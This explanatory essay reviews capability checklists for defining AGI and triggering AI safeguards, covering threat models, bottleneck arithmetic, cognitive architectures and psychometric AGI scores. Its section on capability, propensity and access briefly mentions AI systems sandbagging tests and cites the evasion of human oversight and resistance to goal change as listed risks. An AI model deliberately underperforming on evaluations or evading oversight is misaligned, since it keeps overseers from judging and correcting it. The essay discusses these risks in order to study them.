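# Which Capabilities Belong on a Checklist of Dangerous General Intelligence

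## What a capability checklist is for and how to test its entries

A capability checklist is a list of abilities for judging how advanced or dangerous an artificial intelligence (AI) system is. Typical entries are reasoning, long-term memory, planning, hacking, persuasion and knowledge of how to make biological weapons. Researchers write such lists to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. AI companies and governments write them to decide when a system needs stronger safeguards, such as tighter security or limits on who may use it.

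A list written for one of these two purposes can fail badly at the other. The purposes are easy to confuse because their lists look alike and share many entries.

### Defining AGI and triggering safeguards

A definition of AGI has to cover every important human ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines AGI as a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A system that lacks an important human ability is therefore not yet AGI, however well it does on the rest. On a list that triggers safeguards, any one entry is enough. If an AI can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, its lack of long-term memory hardly matters.

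A definition of AGI would therefore give a late warning, because a system meets it only after gaining the last required ability. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, notes that the severe risks people associate with AGI, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, could appear to a lesser degree in systems that fall short of it. A program that only finds flaws in software might also deserve strict safeguards, though nobody would call it generally intelligent.

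*Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review covering 101 definitions of 69 terms, separates three reasons for defining advanced AI: to build it, to study its effects and to regulate it. A term in a law works only while it remains a good proxy for the law's goal, and the review calls a failure of this kind "governance misspecification". In the 1990s, for example, US export controls set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. As chips improved, officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade, and the controls became less and less effective at keeping computing power from adversaries.

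There is nonetheless a serious case for keeping the two purposes together, and one of the earliest definitions of AGI is based on it. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper about future arms races, Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland argued that people limit industrial production and military operations more than materials or technology do. People get tired, make mistakes and resist orders to fight senseless wars. A general replacement for the human brain would remove those limits, and a self-running production and war machine could go into action "without delay or resistance". Rival states would then feel pressure to arm first.

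Gubrud's definition of advanced AGI follows from that danger. It covers AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and are usable in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud does not require these systems to be "conscious" or to have "any other competence that is not strictly relevant to their application".

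That last clause is still a good test of relevance. Gubrud had in mind a fully automated war economy, which needs substitutes for people in almost every kind of work, so generality was itself the dangerous property. The argument is weaker when harm takes only a few kinds of work. A criminal gang, for example, does not need an AI that can run a mine. Gubrud also expected real systems to be only roughly human-like and to bypass human equivalence, which fits poorly with a definition that uses the human brain as its standard.

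### Capability, propensity and access

A capability is what a system can do when it is set up well and tries. Testers often get much better results from the same AI after improving its instructions and tools, and a system may "sandbag", or perform below its real ability in a test. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a system lacks a capability than a high score is that it has one.

A capability is something a system can do, a propensity is something it tends to do, and access means the tools, permissions, money and connections that people give it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act, separates the three in its list of sources of risk. It lists the ability to evade human oversight among 14 capabilities, and harmful resistance to a change of goals among 10 propensities. It puts access to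 tools, computing power or physical systems under another heading, with factors such as the number of users and the motives of people who might misuse the model.

The separation is useful because a change in any one of the three can make a system more dangerous while the other two stay the same. Connecting an AI to a power station's controls increases the harm it could do without making it more intelligent. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act similarly treats risk as increasing with a model's capabilities and reach, and as influenced by its autonomy and access to tools.

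A threat model describes how an AI's abilities could lead to a specific harm, including who acts, what they do at each step and what damage follows. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the AI than with other available help. Researchers measure it by setting two groups the same task and giving one group the AI and the other, for example, only the internet. An AI that recites facts from a textbook may score well on a chemistry test but provide almost no uplift to someone who owns the textbook.

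### Why a threshold is only a proxy for risk

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company or government calls for stronger safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares it with two alternatives. A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A risk threshold states directly how much harm, at what likelihood, would be too much. Safety regulators in other industries routinely use risk thresholds. In the UK nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable.

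People ultimately care about risk, but estimates of risk from AI are still highly unreliable, whereas testers can at least examine abilities. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use threat models to work out which abilities would push the risk past that level, and rely mainly on those abilities when it makes decisions. They also observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was.

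A capability threshold leaves out some of the factors that determine risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports a formula from Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies three probabilities: that the capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if somebody misuses it. Testing the AI helps mainly to estimate the first. The other two depend on how many people want to do harm, how competent they are, how well society has prepared and how the company releases the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) represents the effect of release with a multiplier. The multiplier is 1 for public access through a company's own service and less than 1 for access limited to vetted customers. It may be more than 1 for a model that anyone can download, because users can strip out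 its safeguards. The same capability can therefore be above or below an acceptable level of risk, depending on these factors.

### Four questions for any entry

Four questions help decide whether an entry belongs on a checklist meant to trigger safeguards. They overlap with OpenAI's selection criteria and apply equally to entries from psychology.

1. Does a route to serious harm need the ability?
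2. Is the ability the bottleneck on that route?
3. Does it tell us more than a measure of general capability would?
4. Can anyone measure it before the harm occurs?

Safety engineers commonly use fault trees and event trees to find out what a disaster requires. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it, while an event tree starts from a first mishap and works forward through what could follow. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace the first large-scale use of both to a 1975 US study of nuclear reactors. These methods assume that people can identify most of the ways to fail in advance. As Jackson and colleagues point out, that assumption is a poor fit for a general-purpose AI in an open-ended setting, and there is no consensus yet on the best method.

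The best argument for keeping abilities that aren't required for any known route is that nobody can list every route, so a broad inventory of human abilities might cover a danger that the threat modellers missed. This argument supports watching general capability, but it gives little reason to choose memory over musical talent, for example, so each entry still needs its own justification.

### The bottleneck, with numbers

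A bottleneck is the step that most limits a route's success at present. Suppose a gang wants to take over a company's network and hold its files to ransom. The gang must choose a suitable victim, trick an employee into letting it in, seize the main servers unnoticed and lock the files. Let the chances of success at these steps be 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 (the figures are invented). Every step has to work, so the chance for the whole route is the product:

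0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.073

If an AI raises the gang's chance of seizing the servers from 0.1 to 0.5, the chance that the whole route succeeds rises to 0.36, five times its old value. If the AI instead tricks employees without fail, that chance rises only to 0.081. A step that already works nine times in ten can improve by at most a ninth, while a step that works one time in ten can improve tenfold. A checklist entry for "writes convincing emails" would therefore track a capability that barely raises this gang's chance of success.

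The calculation treats the steps as independent, so that success at one does not alter the odds at another, and an AI can improve its odds at one without changing the rest. Real steps are seldom independent. For example, a gang good enough to seize the servers is probably also good at fooling employees. Anterola and colleagues deal with part of this difficulty by defining the chance of each step *given* that all the earlier ones have succeeded. The product of these conditional probabilities is exact whether or not the steps are independent.

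Testing each step separately does not supply such figures. If 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 are separate success rates and nobody knows how the steps are related, the chance of completing the whole route could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. Raising the weak step to 0.5 moves that range to between 0.2 and 0.5, while raising one of the strong steps to 1 instead leaves it at 0 to 0.1. So the estimate of 0.073 assumes the steps are independent, but identifying the weak step as the bottleneck does not require that assumption, at least when the gaps are this wide.

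A better AI usually improves several steps at once, which is harder to account for. If a new model raised each strong step to 0.95 and the weak one only to 0.2, the route's probability would reach 0.17, more than double its starting value, without a dramatic change in any single step. Murray and colleagues warn that an ability may look harmless by itself and become worrying in combination with another. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each event depends on others, can represent such links, but they become hard to compute as they grow, and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for them.

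An ability that provides another way to complete the weak step can matter as much as one that improves the original method. If the gang can also seize the servers by a second method that works 40% of the time, independently of the first, its chance at that stage rises to 1 − (0.9 × 0.6) = 0.46, and its chance of completing the whole route rises to 0.34.

Risk depends on more than the chance that an attempt succeeds. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempts, times the chance of success, times the damage from each success. If each attempt has a 0.073 chance of success, a gang that makes 100 attempts a year succeeds about seven times. If AI makes no step more likely to succeed but lets the gang make 1,000 attempts a year, the gang succeeds about 73 times. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of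 uplift: a better chance of success, more attacks, and the ability to attack bigger and better-defended victims. Sometimes the bottleneck is a shortage of skilled people, as Gubrud argued about armies and factories.

### General capability and early measurement

Even an ability that passes the first two tests may be redundant. If scores for hacking, chemistry and planning all rise together from one model to the next, a list of ten entries carries little more information than one number. Abilities are also harder to tell apart when a single evaluation draws on several at once, as Murray and colleagues note may happen. An entry passes this third test if it would lead us to treat two systems with equal general ability differently, for instance because one of them had special training in biology.

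Crude general measures such as training compute can flag too many models. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission chapter was written for about 5 to 15 companies, but its lead drafters warned that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years. Koessler and colleagues would use training compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

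METR records proposals to define AGI by economic results, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in the world economy. Whatever their merits as definitions, these measures are useless as warnings, because the system would already be in wide use by the time anyone could read the figures. Tests can be run before release, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which scores on standard tests cannot by themselves reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. A dangerous ability that is hard to measure should still be considered, and access to it should be limited without waiting for a test score.

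### The kinds of list

Existing checklists differ in how their entries are chosen. Researchers in cognitive architecture, who try to build software with the main parts of a mind, list the functions they think any general intelligence needs. Other lists score an AI on the mental skills that psychologists measure in people, with an educated adult as the standard. Levels of AGI, a framework from researchers at Google DeepMind, grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. Companies and lawmakers begin with catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, and list the abilities that could help cause them. Researchers concerned with loss of control ask what an AI would need to escape human oversight and keep evading it. Others would replace the list with a single measure of general capability.

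## Lists from cognitive architecture research

A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole mind, detailed enough to run as software. It specifies how a system stores knowledge, decides what to do next and learns, and it must use the same mechanisms for every task. Langley's *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures* describes the aim as "unified theories of the mind". On this view, general intelligence comes from perception, memory, reasoning, learning and action working together, so a program that can only play chess, however well, has at most a few of the parts.

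Soar and ACT-R are two of the best-known architectures, and both work mainly through if-then rules. When an ACT-R model has to add 2 and 3, a rule that matches this goal retrieves the sum, 5, from memory, and another rule writes it into the goal. Only one rule can act at a time, and the model retrieves facts faster if it has used them often and recently. Every step takes a set amount of time, so ACT-R can't press a button within a tenth of a second of seeing a signal or remember a long list of digits read out at one per second. Its builders count these limits as successes because people have them too.

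Soar breaks a large goal into smaller ones and works through them. Researchers used it to simulate pilots in a US Air Force exercise with 5,000 participants, some of them human pilots.

### Newell's criteria and the Newell Test

Allen Newell, who helped create Soar, wanted a checklist because psychologists were producing many small theories that did not fit together. A theory of short-term memory might correctly predict which words people forget from a list, yet imply that nobody could follow a story. Newell therefore wanted a theory of the mind to meet many demands at once.

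The version in Newell's *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990) has 13 criteria. A mind must behave flexibly, pursue its goals sensibly, act in real time, cope with a rich and detailed world, use symbols and abstractions, use language, and learn from experience. It must also acquire abilities through development, act on its own within a social community, and have a sense of self. Finally, it must be something that nerve cells can implement, embryonic growth can build, and evolution can produce.

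Newell spent less than two pages explaining the list. In 2003 John Anderson and Christian Lebiere, who develop ACT-R, turned an earlier version into a "Newell Test" of 12 criteria and graded two theories on it, ACT-R and classical connectionism. Classical connectionism models the mind as a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the connections between them.

| Criterion | Question for the theory | Connectionism | ACT-R |
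|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Can it in principle compute anything, with lapses? | Mixed | Better |
| Real-time performance | Can it respond as fast as people do? | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behaviour | Does its behaviour work in the real world? | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | How does performance change as knowledge grows? | Worse | Mixed |
| Dynamic behaviour | Can it cope with errors and surprises? | Mixed | Better |
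| Knowledge integration | Can it draw inferences and analogies? | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Is it ready for a language test? | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | Can it explain what conscious processes are for? | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Does it cover the main kinds of human learning? | Better | Better |
| Development | Can it account for how children's abilities develop? | Better | Worse |
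| Evolution | Does it relate to how the mind evolved? | Worst | Worst |
| Brain | Do its parts match parts of the brain? | Best | Worse |

The grades rank each theory's results against its own other results. Every theory receives one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst", because Anderson and Lebiere thought it wrong to grade a rival theory against their own. The table therefore shows where each theory needs work, but not which theory is ahead on any line. Anderson and Lebiere admitted that they had no satisfactory measure for development or evolution, so those grades rest largely on their own judgement.

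Other researchers disputed the method and the entries. *Poppering the Newell Test* (2004) objects that the test stresses areas a theory should cover instead of trying to rule out false predictions. James McClelland and colleagues, who build connectionist models, feared that a push for breadth would distract researchers from informative errors. Their example was a model of why people recognise letters better inside words than alone. The model fitted the data fairly well but got the exact form of the effect wrong. Researchers investigated that error and found that the model needed random variation in its processing. They might have missed this if they had accepted a rough fit and moved on to the next criterion.

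Petros Gelepithis complained that Anderson and Lebiere had dropped Newell's only social criterion and left out emotion, creativity and culture. He also argued that evolution should not be a criterion. Morten Overgaard and Soeren Willert doubted that consciousness belonged on the list. They argued that cognitive theories explain what mental processes do, and that such explanations may never account for what an experience feels like.

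### A roadmap for human-level machines

Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) later applied the same approach to machines with a list in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, which reports the results of a 2009 workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee. They wanted a common way to compare research projects. Their goal, taken from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, was a system that people could teach to do most paid work.

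Their list has 14 areas: perception, attention, memory, learning, reasoning, planning, communication, social interaction, modelling oneself and others, quantitative skill, building and creation, motivation, emotion, and actuation (controlling a body). Each area has several parts. Perception includes smell and taste, and actuation includes tool use and navigation. Emotion covers expressing, controlling and understanding feelings, and motivation covers setting subgoals, delaying rewards and altruism.

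A team that starts with a test environment tends to choose only tasks that suit that environment. A long list of abilities lets the team see what it has left out. Adams and colleagues recommend looking this widely more than they recommend their particular entries, which they say are probably neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI.

Some entries, such as altruism, are propensities rather than capabilities. Adams and colleagues include altruism because people have it. It would be an odd warning sign on a danger checklist, since more altruism should usually make a system safer.

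The workshop's participants also proposed scenarios in which to test these abilities:

- **Video games.** The system receives only the picture and sound, works the controller, and must learn games that its developers did not know about in advance.
- **Preschool.** A robot or virtual character plays with blocks and balls and talks with teachers. In one task, Ben puts a ball in a red box, Sam leaves the room, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. The system must work out where Sam will look for it.
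- **Reading.** The system works through a school reading course, starting with picture books, and takes the same assessments as children.
- **Stories and scenes.** The system retells a film in words, or turns a written story into a film.
- **High school.** The system joins a real class as a figure on a large screen. Hidden staff may handle speech recognition for it, and its marks may depend partly on whether the other students learn more.
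- **Coffee.** A robot knocks at the door of an unfamiliar house, explains itself, finds the kitchen, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions but nobody may help it physically.

The coffee test comes from a remark by Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who doubted that anyone would ever build a robot that could pass it. Adams and colleagues thought that a ten-year-old could pass it in most homes after a week of practice. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, includes the test among possible working definitions of AGI. It would be a poor warning of danger, because an AI without a body would fail it however much damage it could do to a computer network.

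Adams and colleagues suggest a rough scale of progress. A system that does well on tasks covering 25% of the areas, in several scenarios, has made interesting progress. At 50% the progress is very substantial, and at 90% the system is close to human-level general intelligence. The scale counts every area equally, so emotion contributes as much as planning. Equal weighting is reasonable for tracking how much of the human range a machine covers, but two systems with the same score could differ greatly in the harm they could do.

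They also worry that a team could pass by bundling many specialised programs with a switch that selects the right one for each task. To prevent this, they propose including tasks that require learning and generalisation.

### What builders implemented and what they neglected

In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) used the 14 areas to find out what the field had achieved. They examined 84 architectures and more than 900 projects built with them. Most of the effort had gone into memory, learning, reasoning and choosing actions. Every architecture had some form of working memory, which holds information for the task at hand.

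Other abilities were much rarer. Only 7 of the 84 architectures supported creativity, about a third could monitor their own thinking, and very few could reason about what others believe. Almost half had no vision. Builders had also neglected episodic memory, the record of a system's past experiences. They had done so little with numbers that Kotseruba and Tsotsos left quantitative skill out of their analysis.

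Some of this pattern comes from how they chose the sample. They generally admitted only architectures with mechanisms for perception, attention, action selection, memory and learning, which helps explain why memory turned up everywhere. They also recorded whether an ability was present without measuring how good it was, and counted abilities that a team had added for a single project. The missing abilities are therefore better evidence than the ones they found. Even on this generous count, few architectures had any creativity.

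The uses of the architectures help explain the gaps. More than a third of the projects reproduced psychological experiments, mostly on memory, perception, attention and decision making, where the builders could compare their results with human ones. Emotion appeared mainly in systems that interacted with people or stood in for them. In a military simulation built with the architecture CoJACK, fear makes a simulated soldier less likely to choose a plan that confronts a threat. The robot Kismet had drives to engage with people, to engage with toys and to rest, and showed its mood in its face and voice. Emotion is useful in a simulated soldier or a sociable robot, but these examples do not suggest that a machine needs it to be capable.

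No architecture had close to all the abilities that the survey covered, let alone the nearly 3,000 that the psychologist John Carroll identified in people. Later lists for scoring AI draw on Carroll's work. Most architectures needed a separate model or a new set of knowledge for each task. One of the rare exceptions was a single system that could do eight unrelated tasks.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos excluded deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, from their survey because they thought it did not yet offer a unified model of intelligence. The survey therefore shows which abilities researchers in one tradition spent their time on, and it can't be used to judge which abilities are hardest for AI in general or which are dangerous.

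### Performance, mechanism and origin

Some entries on these lists describe what a system can do, others how it works inside, and others how it came to exist. Anderson and Lebiere noticed the difference when they revised Newell's criterion about symbols, writing that he had "confused mechanism with functionality". Symbols are one possible way to combine knowledge from different places, so they replaced the criterion with the ability to combine such knowledge.

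Most criteria in the Newell Test concern performance, including flexible behaviour, speed, language and learning. The criterion of realisation in a brain concerns mechanism. So does the consciousness criterion, because Anderson and Lebiere grade a theory on whether it explains processes such as unconscious learning. The development and evolution criteria concern origin, as does Newell's requirement that a mind could grow from an embryo. Most areas in Adams and colleagues' list concern performance, though a few of their parts, such as motivation based on feelings, describe how a human mind produces behaviour.

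Newell, Anderson and Lebiere had a sound reason to include mechanism and origin. Many different programs could give the same answers as a person, and a psychologist wants to know which one works the way a person does. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, was not a theory of how people play chess. Facts about nerve cells, childhood and evolution help rule out theories that produce the right behaviour in a way no human brain could.

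A danger checklist has no reason to require human mechanisms, because the harm depends on what the system does. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without thinking like a human player. An entry that requires a human mechanism can also miss a system that gets the same result by other means. ACT-R, for instance, has a special memory for its current goal, which lets it carry out long procedures. An entry that required this memory would miss a system that wrote its goals down instead. Anderson and Lebiere point out that a mind without the memory could in principle do this, though it would be slower and make more mistakes.

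A better argument for examining a system's internal mechanisms is that the parts of a mind depend on one another. When ACT-R's builders added perception and movement, they had to redesign how it handled memory and goals. A missing part could therefore limit a system's ability to carry out a long, complicated attack. Testers can also try only a limited number of tasks, so knowing how a system works may help them predict what it will do on the rest. But in each case the mechanism matters as evidence of what the system can do, such as keep a plan going for weeks, and the checklist should name that performance.

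The performance entries would need rewriting too. Anderson and Lebiere judge flexible behaviour by whether a system could in principle compute anything. An ordinary computer already meets that standard, leaving aside its limited memory. For combining knowledge, they require only what people manage from day to day and exclude great discoveries because those are rare. That standard is fair for a theory of the typical human mind but too low for a danger checklist, which has to distinguish a system with everyday knowledge of biology from one that can do the work of an expert virologist.

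## Scoring AI against the abilities of an educated adult

Cognitive architecture researchers chose their entries by asking what a mind must contain, while other researchers take theirs from the tests psychologists give people. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, argue that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so tests of a machine's generality should start with what human minds can do. They define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth of its abilities and how good it is at each.

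The best argument for this standard is that it stays fixed. AI systems keep mastering tasks that once seemed to need a human mind, and each time people change their idea of what would count as AGI. It is harder to adjust a list that psychologists drew up for other reasons, mostly before modern AI existed. Such a list also includes abilities so ordinary that few people think of them as intelligence, such as remembering what a friend said yesterday.

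### How psychologists mapped human abilities

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities that researchers built from more than a century of test results. They mainly used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying abilities that could explain why people's scores on many tests rise and fall together.

Suppose a psychologist gives a thousand people tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and logic puzzles (all the figures here are invented). On a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, the correlation is 0.72 between vocabulary and arithmetic, 0.63 between vocabulary and puzzles, and 0.56 between arithmetic and puzzles. A single hidden ability could produce all three figures if it correlated 0.9 with vocabulary, 0.8 with arithmetic and 0.7 with puzzles. In this model the correlation between two tests is the product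 of their links to the hidden ability:

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

The psychologist then adds two more tests, one of mentally rotating shapes and one of mentally folding them, each of which correlates at 0.6 with the hidden general ability. The model predicts a correlation of 0.36 between the two tests. If the measured correlation is 0.6, the tests share something beyond the general ability, and the psychologist adds a spatial ability to the map.

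*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) summarises the three-level map of human mental abilities that many studies have produced. A general factor, usually called *g*, is at the top. Below it are broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and processing speed, and below those are many narrow ones, such as linking two unrelated pieces of information. Nearly all major intelligence tests now follow this map, although some psychologists dispute it.

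Factor analysis can only find abilities in which people differ. If all thousand people did equally well at something, the method would not detect that ability. The map could therefore leave out an ability that every healthy adult has and some AI systems lack.

### Ten domains and an AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues turned the broad abilities of CHC theory into ten domains and made each worth 10% of an "AGI score". They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

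| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
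| Long-term memory storage | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Say which flat pattern cannot fold into a cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Multiply 9 × 10 × 11 quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

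Hendrycks and colleagues took many of the tasks from tests for people and chose the pass marks themselves. A system earns full marks for science if it gets the top grade in two of three subjects in the Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. It earns full marks for writing if it scores 4 out of 6 on the essays of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. The test for adaptation, part of the reasoning domain, is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test taker uses feedback on each attempt to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards.

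Other pass marks come from existing AI benchmarks. For common sense, a system must exceed 85% on a set of questions about everyday physics and 80% on a set about everyday morality. It may not search the web for those answers, but it may for questions about current affairs.

The result is a set of task descriptions that people can grade by hand. This has an advantage over a fixed set of questions, which a company can train its model on to raise the score without improving the ability. Graders can reword a question or switch to a better test when one appears, but two careful graders may arrive at different scores. The pass marks also differ from an IQ score, which compares a person with a large sample of other people. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% would describe someone "highly proficient" in everything they test, which is much more than having a college degree.

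GPT-5's total is 30 percentage points above GPT-4's. Ten of those points came from sight and hearing, on which GPT-4 scored zero. Reasoning contributed seven and mathematics six. Scores for speed and both kinds of long-term memory did not change.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to reward breadth and say that other weights could be reasonable. Within the domains, planning is worth one point, the same as keeping a musical beat. That would be absurd on a danger checklist, but they do not offer their score as one. They define "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a new pathogen, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could carry out complex attacks on power grids or banks, as separate types of system that might arrive before or after AGI.

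### The missing memory

GPT-5 scores zero for storing long-term memories, its most striking result. In these tasks, a system must take in something new and use it later. For example, a user might ask it to summarise the ending of a draft novel it read the day before, or to format a balance sheet to a standard they discussed earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues call the deficit "amnesia" and think it may be the most important obstacle to AGI.

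Users can work around a model's lack of long-term memory by pasting a whole program into its context window, the material it can consider at one time, or by connecting it to a searchable store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. Long contexts require a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. A search tool can find a fact, but in their view it cannot replace learning from experience.

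A danger checklist should still give credit for workarounds such as a folder of notes, because a system that has one might keep an attack on a company's network going for a week.

These scores are now out of date. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A month later, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test.

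The same assessment reports Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC-AGI tests under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 scored seven out of ten, so GPT-5's profile is a poor guide to newer systems. The 37-point gap between Astra's scores also suggests how much a system can gain when its operators let it keep its earlier work.

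### The trouble with averages

Adding up ten domains worth 10% each is the same as taking the arithmetic mean of the ten scores. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would have an arithmetic mean of 90% but a geometric mean of zero, because the geometric mean is the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together.

An arithmetic mean lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which fits a geometric mean better than the sum they use. They acknowledge that a system with a score of 90% would be seriously impaired if it could not store memories, so they recommend publishing all ten domain scores along with the total.

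Fourati proposes a stricter total that uses a whole family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Each *s* is a domain score between 0 and 1, and *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. When *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. Fourati's coherence-based measure is the average of M(p) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, so systems score higher when their abilities are both high and even.

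GPT-5 scores 58% when *p* is 1 (Hendrycks and colleagues report 57%, but Fourati uses 58%). Its score falls to 50% when *p* is 0.5, 16% when *p* is 0 and almost zero when *p* is −0.5. Averaged over the whole range, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

GPT-5 scored zero in one domain, so its geometric mean should be zero. It comes out at 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth, which stops the formula from breaking down when *p* is negative. Hardly any memory test could distinguish a true score of one millionth from one of one hundredth. But with the domain scores in the table above, replacing zeros with one hundredth instead of one millionth raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 15% to 39% and its coherence-based score from 23% to 36%.

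The measure is just as sensitive to real improvement in the weakest domain. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on storing memories and is otherwise unchanged. Its arithmetic mean would rise three points to 60%, while its coherence-based score would rise from 23% to 54%.

Fourati supports the measure by comparing it with hard reasoning tests. GPT-5's 24% is close to the 10% to 18% that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and GPT-4's 7% is close to the 6% it scored on another difficult benchmark. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other, and the scores would not have matched if the puzzles had been slightly easier.

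The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the abilities. GPT-5 scored 70% of the available marks for reasoning. When Fourati takes a weighted geometric mean of the parts of that domain, the figure drops to 19%, because GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation.

All these averages treat the ten domains alike, which is a more serious problem for anyone concerned with danger. Suppose one system scores zero in hearing, another scores zero in reasoning, and both have full marks in everything else. Both have an arithmetic mean of 90%, a true geometric mean of zero and a coherence-based score of about 38%. The system without hearing could still plan and carry out a long hacking campaign, while the one without reasoning would probably get stuck early. A weakness in one domain can stop an attack, but only if a step of the attack depends on that domain, and many steps do not need all ten.

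### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI systems with people on ten faculties and reporting a profile with a separate result for each. The framework draws on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as test scores.

Eight of the faculties are basic building blocks:

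- **Perception:** taking in information from the surroundings.
- **Generation:** producing text, speech, movements or computer commands.
- **Attention:** focusing on what is relevant.
- **Learning:** gaining new knowledge and skills.
- **Memory:** storing information and retrieving it later.
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions.
- **Metacognition:** monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.
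- **Executive functions:** planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that combine several basic faculties. Burnell and colleagues leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they still recommend measuring it. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed its own domain.

The protocol has three stages. Testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and then calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms. The tasks should be private, so that no system has seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. The people should be a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and they should work with the same instructions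 and tools as the AI.

This is a clear improvement on pass marks that researchers choose themselves, and it makes the human standard easier to interpret. The standard is still higher than it sounds. In one of the profiles that Burnell and colleagues describe, a system beats the median person on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would do that (½¹⁰ = 1/1,024). Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is larger, but most people would fail.

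The scale does not go high enough for judging danger. A system in the 99th percentile outperforms 99 of every 100 people in the sample, but expert virologists are much rarer than one adult in 100, so a profile of this kind could not identify a system with their skills.

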